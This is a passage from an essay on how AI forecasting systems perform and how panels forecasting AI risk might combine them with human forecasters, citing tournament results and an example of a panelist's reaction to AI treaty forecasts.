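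But AI forecasters seem to underestimate AI progress, as human forecasters do. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year at 5%, and counts this as an underestimate. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute said that telling a model to assume fast progress doesn't help, because it then raises all its AI forecasts without working out what fast progress would imply. About a year earlier, the institute had also found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Panels on AI risk depend heavily on conditional questions, such as how likely a catastrophe is if AI can do a researcher's job by 2030.

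Adding many AI systems to a panel as if they were extra people would make the panel's forecasts worse. Most of the systems run on models from the same few companies, so their errors are likely to be related. Including weaker systems can also lower accuracy. In Metaculus's summer tournament, the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. An organiser should choose a few systems by their record on resolved AI questions, combine them into one forecast, and show it next to the human panel's. Keeping the forecasts separate also helps because the companies that make the underlying models have an interest in how risky AI looks.

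A panelist should decide which questions she will use an AI forecast for before she sees the forecast. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. His own movement had put much of its money and effort into such a treaty, and he concluded that the question was probably outside what AI forecasters are good at. He may be right, since neither system has a record on events of that kind. But he decided this after seeing the numbers, and a panelist who dislikes a forecast can always find a reason to call the question unusual.
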